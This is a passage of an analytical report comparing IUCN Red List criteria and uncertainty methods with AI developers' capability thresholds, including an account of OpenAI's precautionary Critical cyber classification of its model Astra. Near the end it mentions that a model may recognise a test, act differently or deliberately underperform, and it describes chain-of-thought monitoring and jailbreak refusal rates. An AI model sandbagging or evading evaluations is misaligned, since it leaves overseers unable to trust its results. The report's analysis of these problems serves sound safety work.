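2. The species has lost 5,000 of 9,000 mature individuals, or 56%. Under A2 this is above the threshold for Endangered (50%) and below the one for Critically Endangered (80%).
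3. Under criterion C, a population of 4,000 is small enough for Vulnerable (under 10,000) but too large for Endangered (under 2,500). The continuing decline easily passes the 10% that C1 requires for Vulnerable.
4. The population is too large to qualify under criterion D by numbers. The assessor has no map good enough for criterion B and no model for criterion E.
5. The results are Endangered under A2 and Vulnerable under C1. The more serious one stands, so the species is Endangered.

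If hunting had caused the decline and had completely stopped, the assessor would use A1 instead, and the same 56% would qualify only as Vulnerable. The listing also shows which criterion the species met, so a reader can dispute the reason for its category.

The result depends on measuring the decline over the right period. If the species lost the same proportion every year, it declined by about 29% in the last ten years. An assessor who used that figure would conclude that the species didn't meet A2 at all. IUCN calls this a common mistake and gives published examples. A threshold is valid only for a quantity measured the way the criteria define it.

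Range has the same problem, because the area a species is recorded as occupying depends on the size of the map squares, even when its rarity doesn't change. Suppose a plant grows at 30 sites, so far apart that each falls in a separate square. In the standard two-kilometre squares, it occupies 120 km², within the limit for Endangered under B2. With 500-metre squares, it would occupy 7.5 km², within the limit for Critically Endangered. With ten-kilometre squares, it would occupy 3,000 km², outside every limit.

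### Where the thresholds came from

Georgina Mace and the biologist Russell Lande published the first numerical proposal in 1991. They defined each category by a probability of extinction over a set time, then suggested population sizes and rates of decline that roughly corresponded to that probability. They had mainly vertebrates in mind. In later drafts, IUCN made this probability one of five criteria instead of the definition of a category. According to the CITES paper, it would have been difficult to show that the other criteria matched the stated probabilities. Models that left out some of the risks could also underestimate a species' chance of extinction.

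The thresholds for population size have the strongest basis in theory. Random variation in births and deaths matters little once a population has more than about 100 individuals. Preserving genetic variability for hundreds of years takes an "effective" population of at least 50, which usually means 250 to 500 actual individuals, because many leave few offspring or none. For criterion C, IUCN started from estimates like these and adjusted them to suit its timescales. The paper treats the theoretical figures as rough guides, since biologists have trouble estimating the quantities behind them.

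No comparable theory links the size of a species' range to its probability of extinction, because the same area can hold a hundred individuals of one species and a million of another. IUCN's experts chose the thresholds for criterion B largely by trial and error, testing them on species they knew.

Practical limits set the highest and lowest thresholds for criterion A. IUCN explains that the highest is a 90% population decline because, with a higher threshold, a species might go extinct before anyone could list it as Critically Endangered. The lowest was 20% in the 1994 version, but IUCN raised it to 30% to separate real declines from ordinary fluctuations. The other thresholds are spread roughly evenly between these two.

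The designers also had to decide which errors to accept. If a population loses the same number of animals each year, its percentage decline accelerates. Other declines slow down and stop, which is what fishery managers usually intend when they reduce a stock to a productive level and hold it there. Thresholds low enough to identify an accelerating decline in time will also include some well-managed fish for a while. IUCN knew this and still based listings on the decline data, reasoning that such species would soon stop qualifying. Critics of managed harvests and critics of the criterion have argued about this ever since.

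IUCN is open about its reliance on judgement. It states in its standard that experts generally consider the levels appropriate, "even if no formal justification for these values exists". Mace and colleagues later explained the reasoning in *Quantification of extinction risk* (2008) and noted that choices about matters such as depleted species, restricted ranges and rarity affect how people should read and use red lists.

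The guidelines reject the criticism that the thresholds are arbitrary, but state that the boundaries are necessarily subjective. Extinction risk is continuous, so someone has to choose where to draw the lines. The guidelines defend the thresholds on the grounds that each threatened category contains a useful share of species, rather than almost none or nearly all.

That is a good reason to think the categories sort species usefully, but it doesn't show that they correspond to particular probabilities. Thresholds that were all somewhat too strict or too lenient could produce an equally useful spread. Tests on species whose fate is known are better evidence on that question. Collen and colleagues warn against applying the probabilities in criterion E to species listed under the other four criteria. For example, a bird listed as Vulnerable because its population fell by 35% doesn't necessarily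 have a 10% chance of extinction within a century.

### What risk is acceptable

A threshold for "high risk" doesn't determine how much risk a society should tolerate. American officials have to answer that question because the Endangered Species Act requires them to decide which species to protect. In 2024 the biologist George Wilhere published an article on the Act and acceptable risk in *Biological Conservation*. Akçakaya responded with a letter, *Extinction risk categorization in the IUCN Red List* (2024).

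According to Michigan Tech's *What Is An Endangered Species?* (2020), American decision-makers and their expert advisers have tended to accept a 5% risk of extinction over 100 years. That is about 500 times the natural risk for a typical vertebrate species, which was 1% over 10,000 years, or about 0.01% per century, before humans began to raise it. The page argues that the law and the general public seem to accept only a lower risk than the experts do. Two advocacy groups, the Humane Society of the United States and the Center for Biological Diversity, partly funded the research it describes. Their funding doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is relevant to the page's conclusions about policy.

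A 5% risk over a century is below the Red List's 10% threshold for Vulnerable under criterion E. A species at that level of risk could be left out of the threatened categories even though most people would want it protected. The Red List leaves legislators to decide how much risk is tolerable.

AI developers can't leave that decision to others so easily. OpenAI requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it doesn't define "sufficiently" with a probability, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

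### The wording of AI thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions, the same structure as the Red List's first rule. The first condition is about finding and exploiting flaws, and the second is about planning and carrying out whole attacks. The table covers each of the main phrases.

| Phrase in OpenAI's threshold | Whether a test can settle it |
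|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Yes. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Testers can run the exploit and check whether anyone had reported the flaw. |
| "all severity levels" | Yes, once OpenAI says which severity scale it uses |
| "many" | Not without a number |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Partly. Experts have to judge which systems qualify, and testers need safe copies of them |
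| "without human intervention" | Yes, from a record of the test |
| "novel strategies" | No. Experts have to judge whether a strategy is new |
| "only a high level desired goal" | Partly. Someone must decide how much detail a goal may contain |

If a criterion requires a model to break into "many" hardened systems, even flawless tests can't settle whether three is enough. In conservation, the uncertainty is usually in the measurement. Biologists may not know whether a species has 2,000 mature individuals or 3,000, but everyone agrees that the line is at 2,500, so more fieldwork can reduce their uncertainty. OpenAI had to decide what words like "many" meant when it rated its model Astra.

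OpenAI gives more numbers for AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in this area if it is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It is also Critical if it causes a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

The leading and lagging indicators resemble the Red List's separate criteria for future and past declines. The lagging indicator is easier to check, but it comes late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI will have made 15 months' worth of progress at its 2024 rate before the condition is met. OpenAI says it worries that capabilities at this tier could outrun its ability to oversee them, so a warning that late may be of little use. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but someone would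 have to judge what counts as "superhuman".

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also has two alternatives. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it doubles the rate of progress. The numbers make the threshold clearer than a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration" would, but both conditions still require some judgment. Anthropic can calculate what a model costs to run and what its researchers cost to employ. While the researchers are still doing some of the work, Anthropic will find it harder to establish whether the model could do all of it.

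To measure a doubling of progress, the company needs an index of progress and a way to separate the model's contribution from that of extra chips or new staff. The two companies also chose different numbers. If both measured from the same baseline, a tripling of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but wouldn't meet OpenAI's lagging indicator.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry shows how a comparison group can help. It covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Researchers can test this by giving one group of novices the model and another only the older tools. The fixed date also keeps the standard from loosening as stronger AI tools become common. But OpenAI doesn't say how large a difference is "meaningful", so two people could agree on a trial's results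 and still disagree on the tier.

Some dangers have no thresholds because they are too hard to measure. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for areas where the harm is plausible, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and where tests can closely track the potential for harm. Areas that don't meet all five conditions, including a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its tendency to underperform in tests, go on a separate research list. The Red List's designers dealt with missing measurements by providing several routes to the same category. OpenAI's approach is reasonable if the aim is to avoid meaningless ratings, but it can leave a danger without a tier because the tests are poor.

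### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which developers can calculate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European Union's.

Applying the European or American threshold does not require an expert to judge whether a model is "advanced". A common way to estimate the operations needed to train a language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, over the European threshold but far below the American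 one.

As with the area of a range, the total depends on what people count. A developer may train a model on text, train it further by trial and error, and then adapt it for a product. California's law counts all three stages. A developer who counted only the first could get a lower total and wrongly conclude that the law didn't apply.

The more serious weakness of a threshold based on training operations is that better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Range size is also a rough guide to extinction risk, which is why criterion B requires two other signs of risk. The European law compensates by allowing regulators to include models below the threshold and exempt models above it. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies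 but does not measure what their models can do.

Training compute is easy to check, so it makes sense to use it to decide which models need closer examination. It would be a poor basis for choosing between High and Critical, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

### Thresholds stated as risk

A developer could avoid proxies and say how much risk is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined this idea in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The authors consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to the harm people want to prevent, but harder to evaluate reliably.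 They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

A hypothetical calculation shows why reliability is the main problem. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously attempt a major cyberattack with a model's help, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and the model then raises their chance of success by one percentage point. The model adds about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year. But if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 27%, a range wide enough for a company to defend almost any decision.

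Mace and Lande's original plan was close to this recommendation. They began with probabilities of extinction and looked for measurable quantities to match. IUCN's later experience suggests that the matching will be difficult. After three decades, and with far more data on extinctions than anyone has on AI catastrophes, IUCN still tells readers not to convert the other criteria into the probabilities of criterion E. AI developers can still gain something from trying, because outsiders need a stated risk threshold to judge a capability threshold, for example whether "many" should mean five systems or fifty.

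Since 2024, companies and governments have put numbers on the size of the harm more readily than on its probability, as OpenAI did in its 2025 definition of severe harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but on probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk. This is close to what Koessler and her colleagues recommended, except that the estimates are optional. None of these documents sets a maximum acceptable probability.

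### An illustrative set of AI criteria

The criteria below are this report's own and show how the Red List's structure would look in an AI scheme. They apply to a model's cyber capabilities without safeguards. As on the Red List, meeting one criterion is enough to qualify for a tier, and a model is placed in the highest tier it qualifies for. The numbers are guesses at useful levels and have no more formal justification than IUCN's.

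| Criterion | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: share of 200 fixed hacking tasks that the model solves, with ten attempts at each | 50% | 90% |
| Task length: time a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| New flaws: serious unknown flaws that the model finds and exploits in 30 days, in copies of 20 widely used programs | 1 | 10, in at least five programs |
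| Help to novices: how many times likelier novices are to break into a practice network with the model than without it | 2 times | 5 times |
| Modelled risk: added yearly probability of an attack costing over $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

The definition has to include the number of attempts, for the same reason that IUCN fixes the size of its map squares. A model that solves each task 30% of the time would score about 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten, assuming the attempts are independent. The task-length criterion uses human working time to put very different tasks on a common scale, much as IUCN uses generation length for different species.

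The scheme works until a test is saturated, meaning that most new models score close to the maximum. Here are four invented models, none of which has been through the novice trial or the risk modelling. The testers' longest task takes a person 40 hours.

| Model | Test set | Task length | New flaws | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 62% | 12 hours | 2 | Middle |
| This year's model | 96% | 30 hours | 4 | Top |
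| Its successor | 99% | At least 40 hours | 60, in nine programs | Top |
| A small model trained on leaked answers | 92% | 3 hours | 0 | Top |

The successor found 15 times as many flaws as this year's model, but both are in the top tier and have almost the same test-set score. The small model is also in the top tier, although it can do little beyond the tasks whose answers it has seen. A model needs to meet only one criterion to be placed in a tier, so a saturated test set puts nearly every new model in the top tier, whatever its other results.

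The task-length criterion fails in the opposite direction. Since the testers have no task longer than 40 hours, no model can reach the 80-hour threshold, however capable it is. If task length were the only criterion, the successor could not be placed above the middle tier.

Criterion A on the Red List also has a maximum, a 100% population decline, but that maximum is extinction, the event whose risk the categories measure. A 100% score on a test means only that the testers have no more questions to ask. Counting new flaws postpones this problem because the count has no fixed maximum, though it depends on how many flaws people have already repaired.

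The designers could remove the saturated test set. The small model would then fall below both tiers, as it should. But this year's model would drop from the top tier to the middle one without having become any less dangerous.

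## Choosing a tier when the evidence is uncertain

The Red List's thresholds are exact, but assessors seldom have exact numbers. Two assessors with the same rough counts could choose different categories because one worried about missing a threatened species and the other wanted firm evidence before listing it. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* that IUCN had no specific guidelines for such cases, and proposed a method that left the criteria and thresholds unchanged. The assessor enters a range for each uncertain quantity and gets back either a single category or a range of plausible ones. IUCN's guidelines have included the method since 2001, as Akçakaya and colleagues note in their 2026 review.

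### From uncertain numbers to a range of categories

For each quantity, the assessor gives a best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible values. These can come from statistics, one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group, as long as the assessor states and justifies the method. Where there are enough data for statistics, IUCN suggests a 90% confidence interval.

The range should cover only what people don't know, not differences between regions or ordinary changes from year to year. If a species has declined by 10% in one region and by 80% in another, both figures may be well established, so the assessor should enter an average weighted by each region's starting population instead of "10% to 80%".

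Assumptions can widen the range of estimates more than poor counts do. In one of IUCN's examples, biologists have two counts of a population but don't know the shape of its decline. If the population lost either the same number or the same proportion each year, the decline is 66% to 69%, which is Endangered under criterion A2. If two other patterns are also plausible, the range widens to 30% to 76%, and the species could be Vulnerable or Endangered.

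Sometimes the plausible categories aren't next to each other. Criterion B requires a small range and at least two other signs of risk. If a species has a small enough range for Endangered and certainly shows one of these signs, but nobody knows whether it shows a second, it is either Endangered or Near Threatened. The assessor must then choose the most plausible category and explain why, and IUCN allows them to choose Vulnerable, which lies between the two.

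The method uses fuzzy numbers to carry the ranges through the criteria. A fuzzy number is a stack of ranges for the same quantity. The widest range, at the bottom, contains every plausible value, and the ranges narrow to the best estimate at the top. On a graph, the stack usually looks like a triangle, but it has a flat top if the best estimate is itself a range. *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* allows for both shapes. Calculating with fuzzy numbers means doing ordinary arithmetic on one layer at a time.

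Assessors could use probabilities instead, but then they would have to decide how likely each value is. *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2012), a commentary defending the fuzzy method, grants that a Bayesian approach may have merit but argues that assessors would first need an explicit and objective way to assign likelihoods from uncertain data.

### One species and three defensible categories

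A hypothetical species had between 8,000 and 12,000 mature individuals three generations ago, with a best estimate of 10,000. It now has between 4,000 and 7,500, with a best estimate of 5,500. Its range is large. The decline has stopped, so criterion C, which requires a continuing decline, does not apply. Nobody knows why it stopped, so criterion A2 applies.

The smallest plausible decline, from the lowest past figure (8,000) to the highest present one (7,500), is 6%. The largest, from 12,000 to 4,000, is 67%. The best estimates give 45%. Under A2, a species is Vulnerable at a decline of 30% or more, Endangered at 50% and Critically Endangered at 80%.

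| Layer of the fuzzy number | Three generations ago | Now | Decline | Plausible categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plausible value | 8,000–12,000 | 4,000–7,500 | 6–67% | Not threatened, Vulnerable or Endangered |
| Halfway to the best estimate | 9,000–11,000 | 4,750–6,500 | 28–57% | Not threatened, Vulnerable or Endangered |
| Three-quarters of the way | 9,500–10,500 | 5,125–6,000 | 37–51% | Vulnerable or Endangered |
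| Best estimate | 10,000 | 5,500 | 45% | Vulnerable |

The assessor now has to make two choices. The first is how many of the outer layers to ignore, which IUCN calls dispute tolerance. A dispute tolerance of 0 keeps every plausible value, and higher settings discard the extremes. IUCN recommends a low setting, usually 0, because an assessment should reflect how uncertain the evidence is. It accepts that assessors may sometimes want to exclude an extreme value, for instance one that reflects an expert's bias.

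The other choice is risk tolerance. An assessor with a low risk tolerance is precautionary, and lists a species as threatened unless it is very likely to be safe. An assessor with a high risk tolerance lists a species as threatened only on strong evidence, an attitude that IUCN calls "evidentiary". The most precautionary assessor would use the 67% decline and list the hypothetical species as Endangered. One who went by the best estimate would list it as Vulnerable. One who demanded the most evidence would use the 6% decline and not list it as threatened.

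A less extreme assessor could estimate how likely each category is. IUCN's guidelines describe doing this by drawing hundreds or thousands of random pairs of past and present population sizes and calculating the decline for each pair. If the probability is highest at the best estimates and falls in a straight line to zero at each end of the range, there is a 92% chance that the species has declined by at least 30%, and a 22% chance that it has declined by at least 50%. An assessor who wanted 90% certainty would list it as Vulnerable, but one who wanted 95% would not list it as threatened.

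In its standard, IUCN asks assessors to choose a category that is "both precautionary and credible" and to take an attitude that is "precautionary but realistic". The guidelines suggest a risk tolerance between 0.40 and 0.49, on a scale from 0 (most precautionary) to 1 (most demanding of evidence). They also warn against worst-case reasoning, which can produce unrealistic listings.

This advice can lead to more than one answer. Under the guidelines, a precautionary assessor should also choose the highest category when a species' plausible values, without the extremes, cover two or more threatened categories. In the random draws, the middle 90% of declines run from 28% to 56%, so by this rule the species is Endangered. The suggested risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49 points to Vulnerable, at least in a simplified version of the method where 0 stands for the largest plausible decline, 1 for the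 smallest and 0.5 for the best estimate. That range corresponds to declines of about 45% to 49%, just below the threshold for Endangered.

Because a careful assessor could defend either category, readers need to know how the assessor chose. IUCN requires a single category in the listing itself, and asks for the range of plausible categories and the assessor's attitudes to uncertainty in the documentation. (If every category is plausible, the species is Data Deficient.)

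For the global Red List, IUCN wants assessors to apply the same risk tolerance to every species, regardless of its economic or social importance, its chances of recovery or the cost of saving it. Otherwise an assessor could be cautious about a popular animal but demand stronger evidence of risk for one that stands in the way of a mine, and nobody could compare the two listings.

### Ranges in practice

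The polar bear shows how much uncertainty a single category can hide. *Conservation status of polar bears* projected the world's population over three generations, or 35 to 41 years, using three approaches to relating the number of bears to sea ice. It put the probability of a decline greater than 30% at 71%, with a range from 20% to 95%. The probability of a decline greater than 50% was 7%, with a range from 0 to 35%, and the probability of one greater than 80% was below 1%. The paper describes these results as consistent with listing the species as Vulnerable. That is reasonable, but someone who saw only the category wouldn't know that the projections depended heavily on the assumptions.

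Not all assessors have followed the procedure this carefully. The Red List's database includes a module that does the fuzzy calculations. *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), a short online note, reports that the module was optional as of July 2020 and that Akçakaya was trying to make it compulsory. The note adds that academics argue about whether to use 90% or 95% intervals, though almost no species has the data to calculate either, and that some assessors would rather not think about uncertainty at all.

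According to the note, assessors using a related method for judging whether a species is already extinct seemed to enter narrower ranges than was prudent. That would be a serious weakness in any scheme that relies on ranges, because an overconfident assessor can set the risk tolerance correctly and still exclude a category that should have been considered plausible.

### Acting before a tier is confirmed

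AI developers face a similar choice when tests can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model could keep the company's basic ASL-2 safeguards only if testing showed that it was far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed them, upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, and test further to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. This is precautionary classification, because the model goes into the higher tier when the company can't rule that tier out.

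Anthropic's rule also gives a developer a reason to test well, because poor testing leads to stricter safeguards. If the higher tier required proof of danger, a developer could keep a model in the lower tier by running few or easy tests.

The tests often leave the same kind of doubt that Anthropic had about biology. For example, the company was willing to rule out its two thresholds for automating AI research if a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. But a model that could complete them might still be far from replacing a researcher.

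When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them as a "precautionary and provisional action." The company had prepared for this. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its previous model hadn't needed the safeguards, but that upcoming models were increasingly likely to. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

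A reader discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted Anthropic's statement and was unsure how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both have the same safeguards, but Anthropic claims to know only that the first has reached ASL-3. Anyone who counts ASL-3 models to see how fast dangerous abilities are spreading needs to count confirmed and precautionary cases separately.

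### The Astra case

OpenAI made a similar decision about its highest tier in August 2026. After several days of internal evaluations of Astra, along with expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had placed earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's announcement of the decision on 7 August described "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity but gave no test scores.

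OpenAI tightened its controls before it had confirmation. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

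It is hard to tell how much delay the Critical finding caused, because OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that incident, but OpenAI responded to it by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The company then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's tier, it restarted the large run it had paused. The stricter controls on internal work are better evidence of what precautionary classification achieves than the two-week pause, because OpenAI presented those controls as a response to the finding.

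The further tests show how a developer can move from suspicion to a decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure any further improvement. Because Astra might also have seen material about the flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text to do it. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

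Experts then directed Astra to attack well-defended targets. Besides the attack on a hardened browser, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

A sceptic could still have asked OpenAI for more detail. Its announcement describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, plus the test on V8. The company may have had other results, but it didn't explain why the ones it described amounted to the "many" systems in its threshold. It also didn't state which of the threshold's two conditions Astra met, although its description of the model's abilities closely follows the first. IUCN calls doubt about what a term means semantic uncertainty, and tries to reduce it by explaining its terms in detail.

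Outside results were also open to interpretation. The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, called Elite. A precautionary assessor would emphasise the rise from 15% to 38% in one generation, while one who wanted firm evidence would point to the lack of any Elite solutions. Irregular's levels don't correspond to OpenAI's tiers, so neither reading settles which tier Astra belongs in.

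OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the tier, because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, which is one reason OpenAI added further filters and monitoring.

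Precautionary classification put OpenAI's stricter controls in place 25 days earlier than waiting for confirmation would have. Acting early matters most for a tier like Critical, which requires safeguards during development, because a developer that waits for proof may finish building the model before the requirement takes effect.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind tries to start this process earlier. For each Critical Capability Level, it defines alert thresholds, which should give warning when a model might reach the level before its next full assessment. These thresholds can be based on test results, expert judgement and other information. When a model reaches a threshold, staff assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and prepare a response plan, with outside experts if needed.

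The distance between the alert threshold and the capability level is a safety buffer. Suppose a model reaches the level when it can solve 80% of the tasks on a test. New versions improve by up to 10 percentage points between assessments, and the test may underestimate a model by 5 points. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 65%. If progress doubled to 20 points, the company would have to lower the threshold to 55% or test twice as often. Google DeepMind's framework provides for both responses but doesn't set such numbers.

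The closest equivalent on the Red List is Near Threatened, which includes species that are likely to qualify for a threatened category soon. A species stays in Near Threatened as long as that is true. Google DeepMind, however, can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the capability level and its risks are acceptable. Moving the threshold is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it could also become a way to postpone an unwelcome finding. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

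In the Astra decision, OpenAI didn't know whether the model was already Critical. Alert thresholds instead account for what a model may become before its next test. A developer needs to plan for both kinds of uncertainty, because an early alert is of little use if the full assessment that follows is ambiguous and the company has no rule for deciding such cases.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

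When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability, it might have meant a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Neither that announcement nor the confirmation gives a probability, a range of plausible tiers or a general rule for how much doubt is enough. Anthropic's 2025 rule is more explicit because it specifies in advance what happens when the company can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, but it doesn't give a probability either. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

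Under IUCN's standard, a precautionary assessor lists a species as threatened unless it is "certain" that the species is not. The later guidelines changed "certain" to "highly likely", which is much easier to apply. If an AI developer needed certainty to rule out a tier, it would have to place almost every advanced model in the top tier.

Even a moderate reading of "cannot rule out" is more cautious than the Red List's approach. Biologists estimated a 7% chance that the polar bear population would decline by more than 50%, with the highest estimate at 35%. They couldn't rule out Endangered, so under the AI developers' rule the polar bear would be listed as Endangered instead of Vulnerable. Such caution may place too many models in tiers that are too high, but there is a good argument for some of it.

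The argument depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *M* be the harm from leaving a dangerous model in the lower tier, and *F* the harm from placing a less dangerous one in the higher tier, such as wasted effort and a delayed product. To minimize expected harm, a developer should choose the higher tier whenever the probability that the model belongs there exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). This cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 10% if missing a danger is nine times worse. A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights or a successful attack on a power grid, so a low cut-off makes sense for the top tiers.

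This calculation is compatible with IUCN's rule that cost must not affect risk tolerance if the developer considers costs once, when it writes the scheme, and then uses the same cut-off for every model. A developer that set the cut-off after seeing the test results could choose the one that gave the more convenient tier.

A developer could report such a decision in much the same form as a Red List assessment. The hypothetical criterion for new flaws, for example, puts a model in the middle tier if it finds and exploits one serious unknown flaw in 30 days, and in the top tier if it finds and exploits ten across at least five programs. Suppose a model finds and exploits seven across six programs. The testers think a skilled attacker with better tools would get it to find and exploit eight, and they consider anything from seven to twelve plausible.

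| Item | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Tier | Top, as a precaution |
| Plausible tiers | Middle or top |
| Best estimate | Eight flaws, which is the middle tier |
| Probability that the top tier is correct | 20% |
| Rule for uncertain cases | Use the top tier if the probability is 10% or more, for all models |
| What could change the decision | A second 30-day test by an outside team with better tools |

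The probability is a judgement, and another team might estimate 5% or 40%. But readers could see that the tier was a precaution, and they could argue about the estimate and the rule separately. Readers would also notice if the developer changed the rule for its next model.

The lower end of this range is fairly secure because the model found seven flaws. The upper end is much harder to estimate, since a test shows what a model did with particular tools, not the most it could do. An undercounted animal population also has an uncertain upper limit, but a model can recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform. Repeating the test may not expose either problem, because the model can behave the same way each time. Testers therefore have to set the upper end partly from other evidence, such as the model's everyday work, and a narrow spread of test scores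 is not a good reason to lower it.

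## Recording that too little is known

When the evidence about a species is so poor that any level of risk would be a guess, Red List assessors can record the species as Data Deficient.

People easily confuse Data Deficient with Least Concern and Not Evaluated. Three hypothetical frogs show the difference. Biologists have found the first in large, stable populations across several countries, so it is Least Concern. An assessor has searched all the records for the second and found only one museum specimen from an unknown forest, so it is Data Deficient. A biologist named the third last month and nobody has assessed it, so it is Not Evaluated. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* warn against treating Data Deficient or Not Evaluated species as if they were not threatened.

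Not Evaluated species are easy to overlook because they don't appear on the Red List website. According to IUCN, a search there also covers a separate catalogue of species names, and a name found only in that catalogue usually belongs to a species nobody has assessed. Their number keeps growing. According to *Ongoing declines for the world’s amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, nearly 400 newly described amphibians were waiting for assessment in December 2022, and biologists were describing more every week.

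A species can be well studied and still be listed as Data Deficient. Zoologists may know how a bat species feeds and breeds but not how many of the bats there are or how far their range extends.

### Rules against using the label too freely

The main test for listing a species as Data Deficient is whether Least Concern and Critically Endangered are both plausible. If the plausible categories run only from Near Threatened upwards, the assessor can't use Data Deficient and has to choose one of them, as for any other species whose category is uncertain. If Least Concern, Near Threatened and Vulnerable are equally plausible, the guidelines suggest Near Threatened.

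The assessor must also consider all five criteria and explain why the evidence is too weak to apply each one. Until someone has done that, the species stays Not Evaluated.

Before recording that too little is known, assessors should use indirect evidence, such as the loss of a species' habitat. IUCN adds that a threatened category may be justified if a species probably has a small range, or if a long time has passed since anyone recorded it. If data cover only part of the range, assessors should try several assumptions about the rest and see which categories result. If too little is known about the distant past and future, they can use criterion A4, whose three-generation window can cover the recent past and the near future.

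IUCN has reasons to be strict about the use of Data Deficient. Mike Hoffmann, a senior scientist at its Species Survival Commission, told Undark (2016) that the category had tended to be "a bit of a dumping ground". An assessor may worry that Least Concern would understate the danger and Vulnerable would overstate it, and can avoid both risks by choosing Data Deficient.

Since 2008 the guidelines have also given assessors two flags to distinguish types of Data Deficient species. "Unknown provenance" is for a species known only from specimens that nobody can trace to a place. IUCN's hypothetical example is a hummingbird known from one skin bought in Bogotá in the 1900s, when some "Bogotá" skins came from as far away as Ecuador. The other flag is for cases where information may be missing because the species doesn't exist, and the few known specimens are hybrids, rare colour forms or young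 birds of another species. Most Data Deficient species need neither flag. The distinction is useful because somebody has to find out where the hummingbird lived, whereas a taxonomist has to work out whether a doubtful species exists.

### How common the label is

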